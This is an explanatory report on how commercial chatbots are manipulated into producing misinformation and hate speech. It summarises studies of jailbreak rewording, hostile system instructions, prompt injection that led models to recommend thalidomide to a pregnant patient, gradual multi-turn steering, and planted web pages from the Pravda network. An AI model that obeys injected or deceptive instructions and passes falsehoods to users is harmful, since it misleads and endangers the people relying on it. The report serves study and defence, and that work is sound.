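# Misinformation and hate speech from manipulated commercial chatbots

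## What chatbots are meant to refuse, and how they can be manipulated

Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer requests made in ordinary language, and many also produce images and audio. Their providers design them to refuse certain requests, including those for fabricated news and for abuse of religious or ethnic groups. People still obtain such material, some through prompt-level manipulation, which means rewording the request or giving it a harmless-sounding purpose. Others use context-level manipulation, which means changing the other material the model receives before it answers, for example by hiding instructions in a document or planting false pages on the web. Measures meant to block prohibited content are called guardrails, and getting a chatbot to produce what its guardrails should block is called a bypass, or more commonly a jailbreak.

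### What goes into an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model receives the user's question as part of a single long sequence, called the context, and everything in the context can affect the answer.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from a business that has built a product on the model (such as a shop's customer-service bot), and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are normally the model's own earlier replies. Tool messages contain output from other programs, such as a web page or a search result. When the model looks something up,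 the software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. Uploaded files also become part of the conversation.

Users usually do not see the system instructions, the text that a developer places before the conversation to set the chatbot's behaviour. They also may not notice when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process and the software trims it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts.

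Instructions from different sources sometimes conflict, so OpenAI ranks them. Certain fixed rules in the Spec come first, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Tool output, quoted text, images and the model's own earlier replies have no authority. In one worked example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for help with an email about it. The article ends with an instruction to search the user's mailbox for sensitive information and forward it to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the email, point out the instruction and ask whether the user meant to include it. If the model obeyed the instruction instead, this would be a prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them.

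OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec, publishing a new edition on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that this edition has a section on how the model should use past conversations and memories to interpret what a user wants. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and called the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

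The ranking has two limits that matter here. OpenAI trains its models to follow it, but concedes that the models in use do not yet fully match the Spec. The ranking also covers instructions, not whether statements are true. A model can therefore accept a false web page that gives no orders, because it treats the page as the information the user asked for. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to June 2026, treats this as a separate class of attack. The attacker fabricates documents, slips them into the collections that a system searches, or makes them more likely to appear in its results, and the system then reasons from bad evidence.

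### Three layers of guardrail

The innermost layer is trained refusal. After the model has learned to continue text, its provider trains it further to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline some requests or to give a limited answer that stays within the rules. This training creates a strong tendency to follow the rules but doesn't guarantee it. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* explains that the model is probabilistic, always produces new and different responses, and may break the guidelines "especially in response to challenging prompts".

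Filters are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A typical filter is a classifier, which assigns a text a label such as "harassment", and the software blocks or flags the text accordingly. Google supplies filters with the Gemini API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the model, to help with problems "such as toxic language and hate speech". It also tells those companies that they are responsible for the safety of the finished product, so two apps running on the same model may have quite different protections. Filters probably work better against hate speech than falsehood, because a slur is easier to spot than a lie that can look exactly like a true sentence. In *Guardians and Offenders*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful content and found that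 most of the work dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label.

The outermost layer is action against accounts. Google uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse, including attempts to get round its protections, according to the enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies confirmed violators and may restrict repeat violators' use of the AI product or their whole Google account. OpenAI also monitors use and withdraws access, and both companies hear appeals. Account action usually comes after the chatbot has produced the harmful text, but investigators can look at weeks of requests together, while a refusal or a filter mostly deals with the current conversation.

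An open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, keeps only the trained refusal. The developer's filters and account controls stay behind.

### What OpenAI and Google prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation", for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and for political campaigning and election interference. They also forbid "circumventing our safeguards", so a bypass breaks the rules regardless of the output. The policies' ban on "unsolicited safety testing", read literally, covers outside researchers who test the safeguards without permission.

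That document mentions hate only as "hate-based violence". Hateful text short of violence has to fall under harassment, or under the separate rules for how the models behave. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, one of those rules in the February 2025 Model Spec was to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is more explicit. It bars content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" and "harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others". Four of its five entries on misinformation, including the one on misleading claims about democratic processes and harmful health practices, end with the words "in order to deceive". These four therefore apply only if the user intends to deceive, which the model cannot observe. Google also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific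 and artistic work, and where substantial public benefit outweighs the harm.

The company's guidelines for Gemini's own output, by contrast, apply regardless of what the user intends. Gemini should not give factually wrong answers that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances, and it should not describe protected groups as inferior or less than human. Neither document clearly rules out an invented quotation from a politician. The quotation may not endanger anyone's health, safety or finances, and whether it breaks the user policy depends on what the user plans to do with it.

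### Four terms and their hard cases

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. If trials of a drug disagree, an article that argues for the drug and reports the unfavourable trials is advocacy. Even if later research discredits the drug, the article did not mislead readers about the evidence available at the time. An article that omits the unfavourable trials is misleading, though every sentence in it may be true. Google's guidelines for Gemini use conflict with "established scientific or medical consensus" as one marker of harmful medical inaccuracy, which works for settled questions but is little help with open ones.

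Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. A spoof news report is false, but it is not disinformation when its author expects readers to get the joke. It becomes disinformation if someone else removes the humour site's name and posts it as news. People who believe that post and share it are spreading misinformation. The wording is the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell them apart by reading the text alone.

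The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech, following the UN's own strategy, as any spoken, written or acted-out communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of "who they are". That covers religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and other identity factors, such as disability or sexual orientation. This working definition has no legal force. International human rights law contains no agreed definition of hate speech, but it prohibits the narrower category of incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

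The UN's definition of hate speech excludes communication about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. It therefore covers a cartoon that draws believers as vermin but not one that ridicules their doctrine. Insults to a minister for being a woman are harder to classify. The sensible reading is that the exclusion protects criticism of the office, and that abuse based on the minister's sex is still hate speech.

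A racist character in a novel poses a different problem. Taken alone, the character's tirade meets the definition of hate speech because it uses discriminatory language about a group. Within the book, it may expose the speaker, and an artistic exception like Google's exists for such work. But anyone can copy a chatbot's text without the surrounding story, and a request for ten pages of tirade with hardly any story is a request for the tirade itself. Rules that are too strict also turn away novelists with legitimate requests. This is a false refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one.

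Sexist content demeans, stereotypes or sexualises people because of their sex or gender. Some of it is hate speech, since gender is on the UN's list, but much of it attacks nobody. For example, a model that writes polite reference letters praising women for warmth and men for judgement is still stereotyping. Zhang and colleagues classify such content as biased, and cite work showing that a model can pass standard tests for explicit bias and still associate certain groups with certain jobs. Research on sex differences is the borderline case. Reporting an average difference in some trait, with its size and uncertainty, is not sexist, but concluding from the average that a particular woman cannot do a job is.

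### Three situations that look alike

Public discussion tends to file every bad output under jailbreaking. Three quite different things can have happened.

**A prohibited request gets through.** The user asks for something the provider forbids, such as a leaflet calling an ethnic group subhuman, and the model writes it. This is a bypass in the strict sense, because the guardrails could reasonably have been expected to stop the request and didn't.

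**A permitted request hides a harmful purpose.** Someone asks a chatbot for a letter to a newspaper from a retired nurse worried about a hospital closure. The user may be a retired nurse who will send it, or a lobbying firm that will sign it with an invented name and request forty more. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page on its election rules, draws roughly this distinction. It allows help with a speech that a person will deliver, but prohibits using the service to produce campaign messages at scale, even if a human checks each one, or to create fake testimonials and comments. Any single request can look the same in either case, so refusal works poorly here and enforcement depends mainly on monitoring accounts.

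An honest user can ask an ordinary question and get a false answer because the chatbot retrieves a page that someone planted to mislead it, then confidently repeats the page's claim in its own words. The request contains nothing to refuse, and there is no reason to suspend the account, since the user is the victim of the manipulation.

OpenAI's classification of risks has moved partway towards this division. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 Spec separates manipulation by third parties from harmful instructions by users or developers, and puts failures that start with the model in a separate category. It has no separate category for the concealed purpose. Failures that start with the model can occur without manipulation. Google acknowledges that language models sometimes produce plausible-sounding text instead of accurate text, and a mistake of that kind is misinformation if it misleads.

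An experiment that counts refusals of openly prohibited requests measures only how often the first kind of failure occurs. A model could refuse every such request and still write the nurse's letter forty times or repeat the contents of a planted page.

### From request to harm

A false or hateful text does little damage while it stays in a chat window. The process that leads from the request to an injured person or a misled public has five steps.

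1. **Request.** Someone asks for the content, openly or in disguise, or arranges for the model to read something that will distort its answer.
2. **Output.** The model produces a text, an image or a recording.
3. **Multiplication.** One output becomes many, through rewording, translation or versions for different audiences.
4. **Distribution.** Accounts, websites or advertisements put the material in front of people. Where this is coordinated and deceptive, aims to sway opinion and hides who is behind it, it is an influence operation.
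5. **Effect.** Some of the audience believes it, shares it or acts on it, or the people it targets are frightened, humiliated or driven out of public debate.

A chatbot may refuse a request for misinformation, and what it does write may never be distributed or reach an audience. A researcher who gets a fake article out of a chatbot has shown only that the chatbot produced it on request. A company that closes a network of accounts has found distribution, but perhaps almost no audience. Language models can also do more than write the original story. Wei and colleagues collect studies in which models tailor one story to different readers, translate it and adapt it to local settings, and others in which they play invented people who comment on it.

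The steps can also form a loop. If an operation publishes a false story on enough websites, a chatbot may find it while searching the web to answer an honest user who doesn't know the story was planted.

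## Why the wording of a request changes the answer

Two people can ask a chatbot for the same false article in different words, and one may get a refusal while the other gets the article. The model has learned from examples which requests to decline, and it generalises from them rather than checking a list of forbidden things, so the stated purpose, language and even politeness of a request can change the result.

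### A purpose the model cannot check

The model cannot verify whether the retired nurse's letter comes from a nurse or a lobbying firm, and a user with bad intentions can easily state a false purpose. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards, partly because these systems cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

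Training rewards a model both for doing what people ask and for refusing what the provider's rules forbid. When it is unclear which applies to a request, a small change of wording can determine whether the model answers. A provider could train its model to refuse at any hint of a bad purpose, but it would then also refuse many honest users, because the same hints occur in legitimate work.

In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 440 requests for articles on claims that fact-checkers had found false and 400 requests for articles on true claims. The model wrote nearly all the articles on true claims and most of those on false ones. The researchers then added a fact-checking step that searched the web, retrieved the five most relevant documents and let a request through only if they supported the claim. This reduced the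 rate of articles on false claims by up to 53%, but it also blocked many on true claims, because the system tended to treat a true claim as false when the search found no decisive evidence.

### Refusal in the opening words

Because a model writes token by token, the start of an answer shapes the rest. An answer that begins as an apology or a news article will probably continue as one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training relies heavily on this effect.

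Researchers compared two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to refuse. On a standard set of 330 harmful instructions, the trained models opened with a stock refusal about 96% of the time. The base models gave harmful answers to 69% (Llama) and 85% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers made the base models begin every answer with an apology and refusal of about six words, those shares fell to 2% and 1%, nearly the same effect as the full safety training.

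A second measurement supported the same conclusion. The researchers calculated how far the trained model's predictions for the next token differed from the base model's at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P is the trained model's probability for a token and Q is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Training had mostly changed whether a model starts to refuse, and had much less effect on what it writes once it has started to comply.

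Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write model refusals put the refusal in the first sentence. Hardly anyone writes half of a harmful article and then stops, so the model rarely sees an answer that recovers from a bad start. In a later stage of training, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad start for the scoring to correct. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that training procedures penalise large departures from the original model to preserve its usefulness, and that altering only the first few tokens is an easy way to get refusals while keeping the departure small.

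A few tokens can change a chatbot's response considerably, and the wording of the request affects how probable those tokens are. The software also picks tokens partly at random, so an identical request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

*How we tricked AI chatbots into creating misinformation* (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, connects this weakness to disinformation and discusses how easily users can get round such safeguards. It is uncertain how well the finding describes today's commercial models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues for this claim. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison on ChatGPT or Gemini because they would need the versions from before the safety training.

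### Uneven coverage of languages and subjects

Refusal training also works better in some languages than in others. Khan and colleagues translated their 440 false-claim requests into eight languages and had native speakers judge whether each model had complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the false articles about Cameroon for 77% of the requests in English, 93% in French and 100% in Urdu. The claims were the same in each language, so only the language can account for the difference. Llama complied with almost every request in Nepali.

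The country named in the request also affected the answer. In a larger run, the researchers filled the same templates with the names of 195 countries and their cities, politicians and news agencies. In English, Llama wrote the false article 66% of the time for the United States and 83% for Eswatini. Rates were generally higher for countries that score lower on the UN's Human Development Index, although the correlation was modest (−0.36).

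Developers may have trained and tested refusals mostly in English and mostly on Western subjects, which would explain most of the results but not all. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in other languages. Khan and colleagues suggest this may be because it tends to refuse when its knowledge is limited. They also found no significant relationship between compliance and each language's share of a large collection of web text, but with only eight languages, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

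Filters also miss many false-claim requests. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for labelling requests safe or unsafe, flagged 43% of them in English, 50% in Urdu and 9% in Igbo. Its predecessor had flagged 6% in English, and Khan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a new category for defamation. That category catches lies about a named person but not, for instance, a false claim about employment figures.

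In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages and reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, higher than in English. They counted an answer as a failure if it either repeated a falsehood or avoided the question. Their figures therefore show that chatbots inform people less well in those languages, but not how often guardrails failed to stop a falsehood.

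### Neutral, leading and malicious prompts

The Sadeghi audit came from NewsGuard, a company that catalogues false claims circulating online. NewsGuard's standard test varies the user's apparent purpose. For each claim, analysts write a neutral prompt that asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt that assumes it is true and asks for details, and a malicious prompt that tries to obtain false content, sometimes with wording meant to get around guardrails. They score each answer as a debunking, a non-response or a repetition of the falsehood. NewsGuard's regular audit, the *AI False Claims Monitor*, tests each chatbot with 30 prompts covering ten claims.

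Some observers have objected that leading and malicious prompts are built to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds that people do use chatbots this way, and that the company's monitoring has found partisans quoting chatbot answers to support false claims and foreign operations using chatbots to generate propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but not to average their results with those from neutral prompts, since the average would describe ordinary use only if a third of all users were malicious.

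*Risky AI*, by Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, applied the design to three voice assistants in February 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. The test used 20 false claims, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, for a total of 60 prompts per assistant. Each malicious prompt was a request for a script that narrated the claim as true.

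| Prompts that produced the false claim | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (20 prompts) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Leading (20) | 2 (10%) | 4 (20%) | 0 |
| Malicious (20) | 10 (50%) | 9 (45%) | 0 |
| All (60) | 13 (22%) | 14 (23%) | 0 |

The opening of NewsGuard's report gives the malicious-prompt rates the other way round, as 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini. The table uses the rates in the report's later text and chart, which are the only ones consistent with the totals of 13 and 14. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* also describes the chart.

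The ranking of the two products hardly matters because they differ by only one answer. With 20 prompts, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 30% and 70%. The gap between neutral and malicious prompts is much too large to be due to chance. The subject also mattered. On foreign disinformation, ChatGPT repeated the claim in 5 of 15 prompts and Gemini in 6. On health, ChatGPT never repeated the claim and Gemini did so once.

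Amazon attributes Alexa+'s clean record to its guardrails and to partnerships with news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers. NewsGuard took the result as evidence that access to accurate news can stop a chatbot from spreading falsehoods. That may be right, but none of the three companies discloses enough to check it. The audit also contained no true stories, so an assistant that declined to write any news script would have done just as well on the malicious prompts. Khan and colleagues' experience with fact-checking is a reason to test that possibility. Alexa+ did often explain why a claim was false, which suggests that it was doing more than declining everything.

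### Experiments on tone and audience

NewsGuard's three prompts involve different tasks, such as answering a question and writing a radio script, so the jump from 5% to about 50% cannot be attributed to wording alone. Other researchers have kept the task the same, or nearly the same, and changed only how they asked for it.

Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, tested whether the tone of a request affects how often a model produces disinformation. They wrote polite, neutral and impolite requests for false social media posts on 11 topics, mostly about health, and sent them repeatedly to four older OpenAI models until they had 19,800 texts. Two of the researchers checked each text. GPT-3.5 produced disinformation in response to 94% of polite requests, 77% of neutral ones and 28% of impolite ones. For GPT-4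 the figures were 100%, 99% and 94%, and the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4 complied with nearly all requests whatever their tone, so politeness could hardly raise the rate.

The researchers also varied the system instructions. When these described GPT-3.5 as helpful instead of simply as an AI assistant, its compliance with impolite requests rose from 28% to 94%. The description didn't mention disinformation, but it seems to have made the model more likely to follow instructions, as one would expect if helpfulness and caution compete.

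The impolite version added urgency as well as rudeness, and each tone was tested with only one wording. GPT-3.5 itself wrote the polite and impolite versions after the researchers asked it for one that a chatbot would probably fulfil and one that it probably would not. The experiment shows that rephrasing a request without changing its harm can greatly affect how often a chatbot complies, but it does not show that politeness caused the difference.

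In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) requested 2,268 articles from six models, based on six false narratives about health and politics. One version of the request mentioned no audience, another named a group such as students or rural residents, and a third also described the group. Refusals fell from about 16% to 14% to 10% across the three versions, although a request to aim a falsehood at particular people might be expected to look more suspicious. The paper gives the rates as 5.2%, 4.5% and 3.5%, but its counts for the individual models fit only if these are shares of all 2,268 texts, and each version made up just a third of them. Most of the refusals came from one model, Google's open-weight Gemma, while GPT-4o refused about 1% of the time.

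Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger experiment for *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*. They used eight models to generate 1.6 million short texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Starting from 324 false narratives, they compared plain requests with requests for texts aimed at 150 invented readers, each defined by country, generation and political orientation. They counted safeguards as bypassed only when the model wrote a fluent text without any warning.

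| Share of texts that counted as a bypass | No audience | Described audience |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 78.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The rate rose for seven of the eight models and fell slightly for Llama. Leite and colleagues did not test Gemini. The increase was largest in English, from 75.6% to 83.5%, and almost zero in Hindi. English had the lowest rate for plain requests but the second highest when the request described a reader, so its reputation as the best-protected language may depend on how people word their requests.

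Neither experiment completely isolates the effect of describing an audience. Describing a reader makes a request longer, and Zugecova and colleagues warn that length might explain part of the effect. In the experiment by Leite and colleagues, the longer requests also asked for cultural detail. These additions may make a request look more like an ordinary writing assignment, though that is a guess.

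An increase of four percentage points is also small compared with a starting rate of 78%. Most of these models wrote most of the disinformation when asked plainly. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports the same pattern for elections, where models complied so broadly that techniques for overcoming refusals were not essential. Wording matters most for a model that refuses many requests. The models in these experiments are now old, and if their successors refuse more, phrasing could affect them more than it affected GPT-4.

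### What a low rate hides

Even a model that refuses nearly everything can give way to persistence. Let p be the chance that a single request gets through. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2% this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
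|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A provider can truthfully report that its model refuses 98% of prohibited requests, even though a user who spends an afternoon rewording one would have a better than even chance of getting an answer.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another, but real requests differ in their chances. Suppose that a test finds an average of 2% because two requests in every hundred always get through and the other 98 never do. Repeating a randomly chosen request fifty times then still succeeds only 2% of the time. If half the requests never get through and the other half do so 4% of the time, fifty repeats of a randomly chosen request succeed about 44% of the time, not the 64% that the formula gives. Whenever the chances vary between requests, putting the average into the formula overstates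 what repetition achieves. Khan and colleagues found rates from 77% to 100% for the same claims in different languages, which suggests that such variation is normal.

Someone who learns from each refusal and changes the request may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, and then the formula gives too low a figure. Earlier refusals in the same conversation also stay in the context and can influence the next answer. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audits weeks later will probably produce different answers, because companies adjust their models, new fact-checks appear online, and results can vary with a user's location, subscription and previous conversations.

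Action against accounts, such as suspension, reduces the number of attempts a user can make, but not always by enough. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in spring 2026, GAO staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got past the safeguards despite refusals, removed answers and suspended accounts. Those tests concerned physical attacks, not misinformation or hate speech.

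How useful a single success is depends on what the user wants. One false article is enough for someone who plans to copy it widely. An operation that needs thousands of different texts depends on the success rate per request, and at 2% it would have to make about fifty requests for each text.

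## How hidden instructions, long conversations and planted pages change the answer

Rewording a request changes only one part of a chatbot's input. The input also includes the developer's system instructions, earlier messages in the conversation, and pages written by strangers that web searches bring in. Any of these can lead the chatbot to give a false answer to an ordinary question, often deceiving the person who asked.

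### System instructions written to deceive

Users generally cannot see a chatbot's system instructions, so they have no way of telling whether the developer has instructed it to lie.

*Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models would obey system instructions to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok Beta and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers used the models' APIs, which let developers write the system instructions, and asked each model the same ten questions twice. The questions, listed in the ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*, included whether vaccines are safe,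 how HIV spreads and whether 5G causes infertility.

Four of the models gave disinformation in all 20 of their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 (40%), for a total of 88 out of 100. The bots' false claims included that HIV is airborne and that garlic can replace antibiotics, and they used fake references and scientific jargon to make the claims plausible. Because the sample is small, Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%, but its difference from the other four models is too large to attribute to chance.

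OpenAI's published ranking places the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, so a developer has no authority to order health disinformation. GPT-4o followed the order anyway. Modi and colleagues also got similar disinformation from a bot in OpenAI's GPT Store, a public catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT. That is more worrying than the API result in one respect, because building such a bot takes no programming and people use it inside ChatGPT itself.

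All five models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. The closest later test, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, found that ChatGPT and Claude resisted every attempt to obtain health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. But the researchers typed their requests into the finished apps as ordinary users. Those apps include the provider's own instructions and filters, so ChatGPT's result does not show that the underlying model would now refuse a dishonest developer's instructions.

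Hostile system instructions can be easier to detect than the lobbying firm's nurse letters because the developer has to write the purpose down. The instructions pass through the provider's servers with every question, so a provider that screens them could catch a plain order to lie about vaccines before any user sees an answer. A careful developer would presumably word the order less plainly. If the developer runs an open-weight model such as Llama on their own machines, no provider can screen the instructions.

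### Instructions slipped in by an outsider

In a prompt injection, neither the developer nor the user wrote the harmful instruction, and it can deceive both of them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes the underlying fault as a model treating an attacker's input as instructions instead of data. Ordinary software keeps instructions and data separate, but a language model relies only on its training to determine which parts of the context to obey.

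Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 medical scenarios, each with six turns, from the first complaint to follow-up advice. At the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message. For the less dangerous recommendations, this text was a subtle nudge suited to the patient's condition. For most of the dangerous ones, it contained invented research findings or treatment guidelines. The researchers ran every scenario three times per model with the hidden text and three times without it, or 216 conversations in total.

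The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with hidden text (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without it. With the hidden text, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it every time and Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36 conversations. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the recommendation remained in 75 of the 108 conversations, though Claude 3 Haiku had dropped it more often than not.

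The 94.4% success rate covers very different harms. In 45 of the 108 conversations, the attack aimed to make the model recommend red ginseng for conditions from high blood pressure to cancer, and it succeeded every time. Other conversations sought a recommendation of thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended it in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times. Lee and colleagues report success rates of 91.7% for extremely harmful advice (33 of 36) and 93.3% for highly harmful advice (42 of 45), but their list of scenarios implies 45 extremely harmful conversations and 36 highly harmful ones. They probably swapped the two, which hardly matters because the rates are so close.

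In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on the leading models of the time. This version simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message before it reached the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four, and in the fifth it began to comply but then corrected itself. None of the three recommended thalidomide without the hidden instructions.

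Five runs of a single scenario show that the attack can work on a strong model, but not how often it works in general. A more basic limit is that in both experiments the hidden text arrived as part of the patient's own message, and models are supposed to give a user's message some weight. Under OpenAI's ranking, instructions in a web page or an uploaded file get no weight, so instructions hidden there might well fail more often.

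The attacker in the browser scenario also needs to have compromised the patient's device, for instance through a browser extension. Code that can alter an outgoing message could probably also alter the answer on the screen, without involving the model. The injection adds flexibility because the model itself generates a defense of the bad advice when the patient asks whether it is safe.

### Why guardrails can weaken over a long conversation

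The user and the chatbot build a conversation together, and the user can steer it. Often nobody in the chat is deceived, because the user wants the prohibited text and the victims are the people who read it later. An honest user can also steer the conversation toward a falsehood without meaning to, by returning to a mistaken belief until the chatbot starts to build on it.

OpenAI's ranking gives no authority to the model's own earlier replies, but they still influence later ones by example. Suppose a user and a chatbot write a novel about a demagogue. After twenty exchanges, the context holds pages of the character's speeches, and the most likely continuation is another speech. Qi and colleagues' finding about opening words suggests one reason this matters for refusals. If a refusal depends largely on how an answer begins, a long run of compliant answers makes another compliant opening more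 likely.

Gradual change is also hard to detect. Each request may go only slightly further than the last, so no single step looks like the point at which to stop. A filter that checks only the latest message might find nothing wrong with a request to make the last paragraph angrier, because the objectionable content is in an earlier message. And when the software trims an overlong conversation, it may drop the early messages that would have shown where the user was heading.

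Lee and colleagues' follow-up turns show that text planted once can keep affecting later answers. It is harder to show that guardrails weaken over time, because a longer conversation also gives the user more attempts. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, a version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot produced medical disinformation in 35 of 50 cases (70%) over four rounds of requests. A model whose guardrails never weakened would reach the same rate if it had an independent 26% chance of giving way on each of four tries. The security company NeuralTrust reported in 2025 that gradual steering had led GPT and Gemini models to produce sexist, hateful and false text.

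A follow-up prompt can also improve an answer. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and says the second answer is usually better. What the user pushes for probably matters more than the number of turns.

### How planted pages reach an answer

Someone who wants to mislead a chatbot's users can publish web pages for it to find. The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network had about 150 sites, including about 40 in Russian with web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network does no reporting and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

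Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder cited traffic of under 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. Yet the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), and NewsGuard counted just 207 false claims among them. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network publishes for AI systems rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, had raised the same possibility a month earlier under the name "LLM grooming".

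One way planted pages could reach a chatbot's answer is through web search. A page has to appear in the results, and the model then has to treat its claim as true. Publishing the claim on many sites makes both more likely, because more copies can match the search and several results that agree can look like independent confirmation.

The other way is through training. Developers train new models on text from the web, and a model that has learned a claim may repeat it without searching. This takes much longer, and it cannot explain false answers about events after the model's training ended. Some evidence suggests that state media influence models through training. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, which the researchers linked to the state's control of the media. However, a country's controlled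 press produces far more text than a network of copied articles.

A false claim about Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, shows how the search route works. In 2025 NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of his voice. Euronews (2025) reported that six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the claim as fact, and that several linked to Pravda sites.

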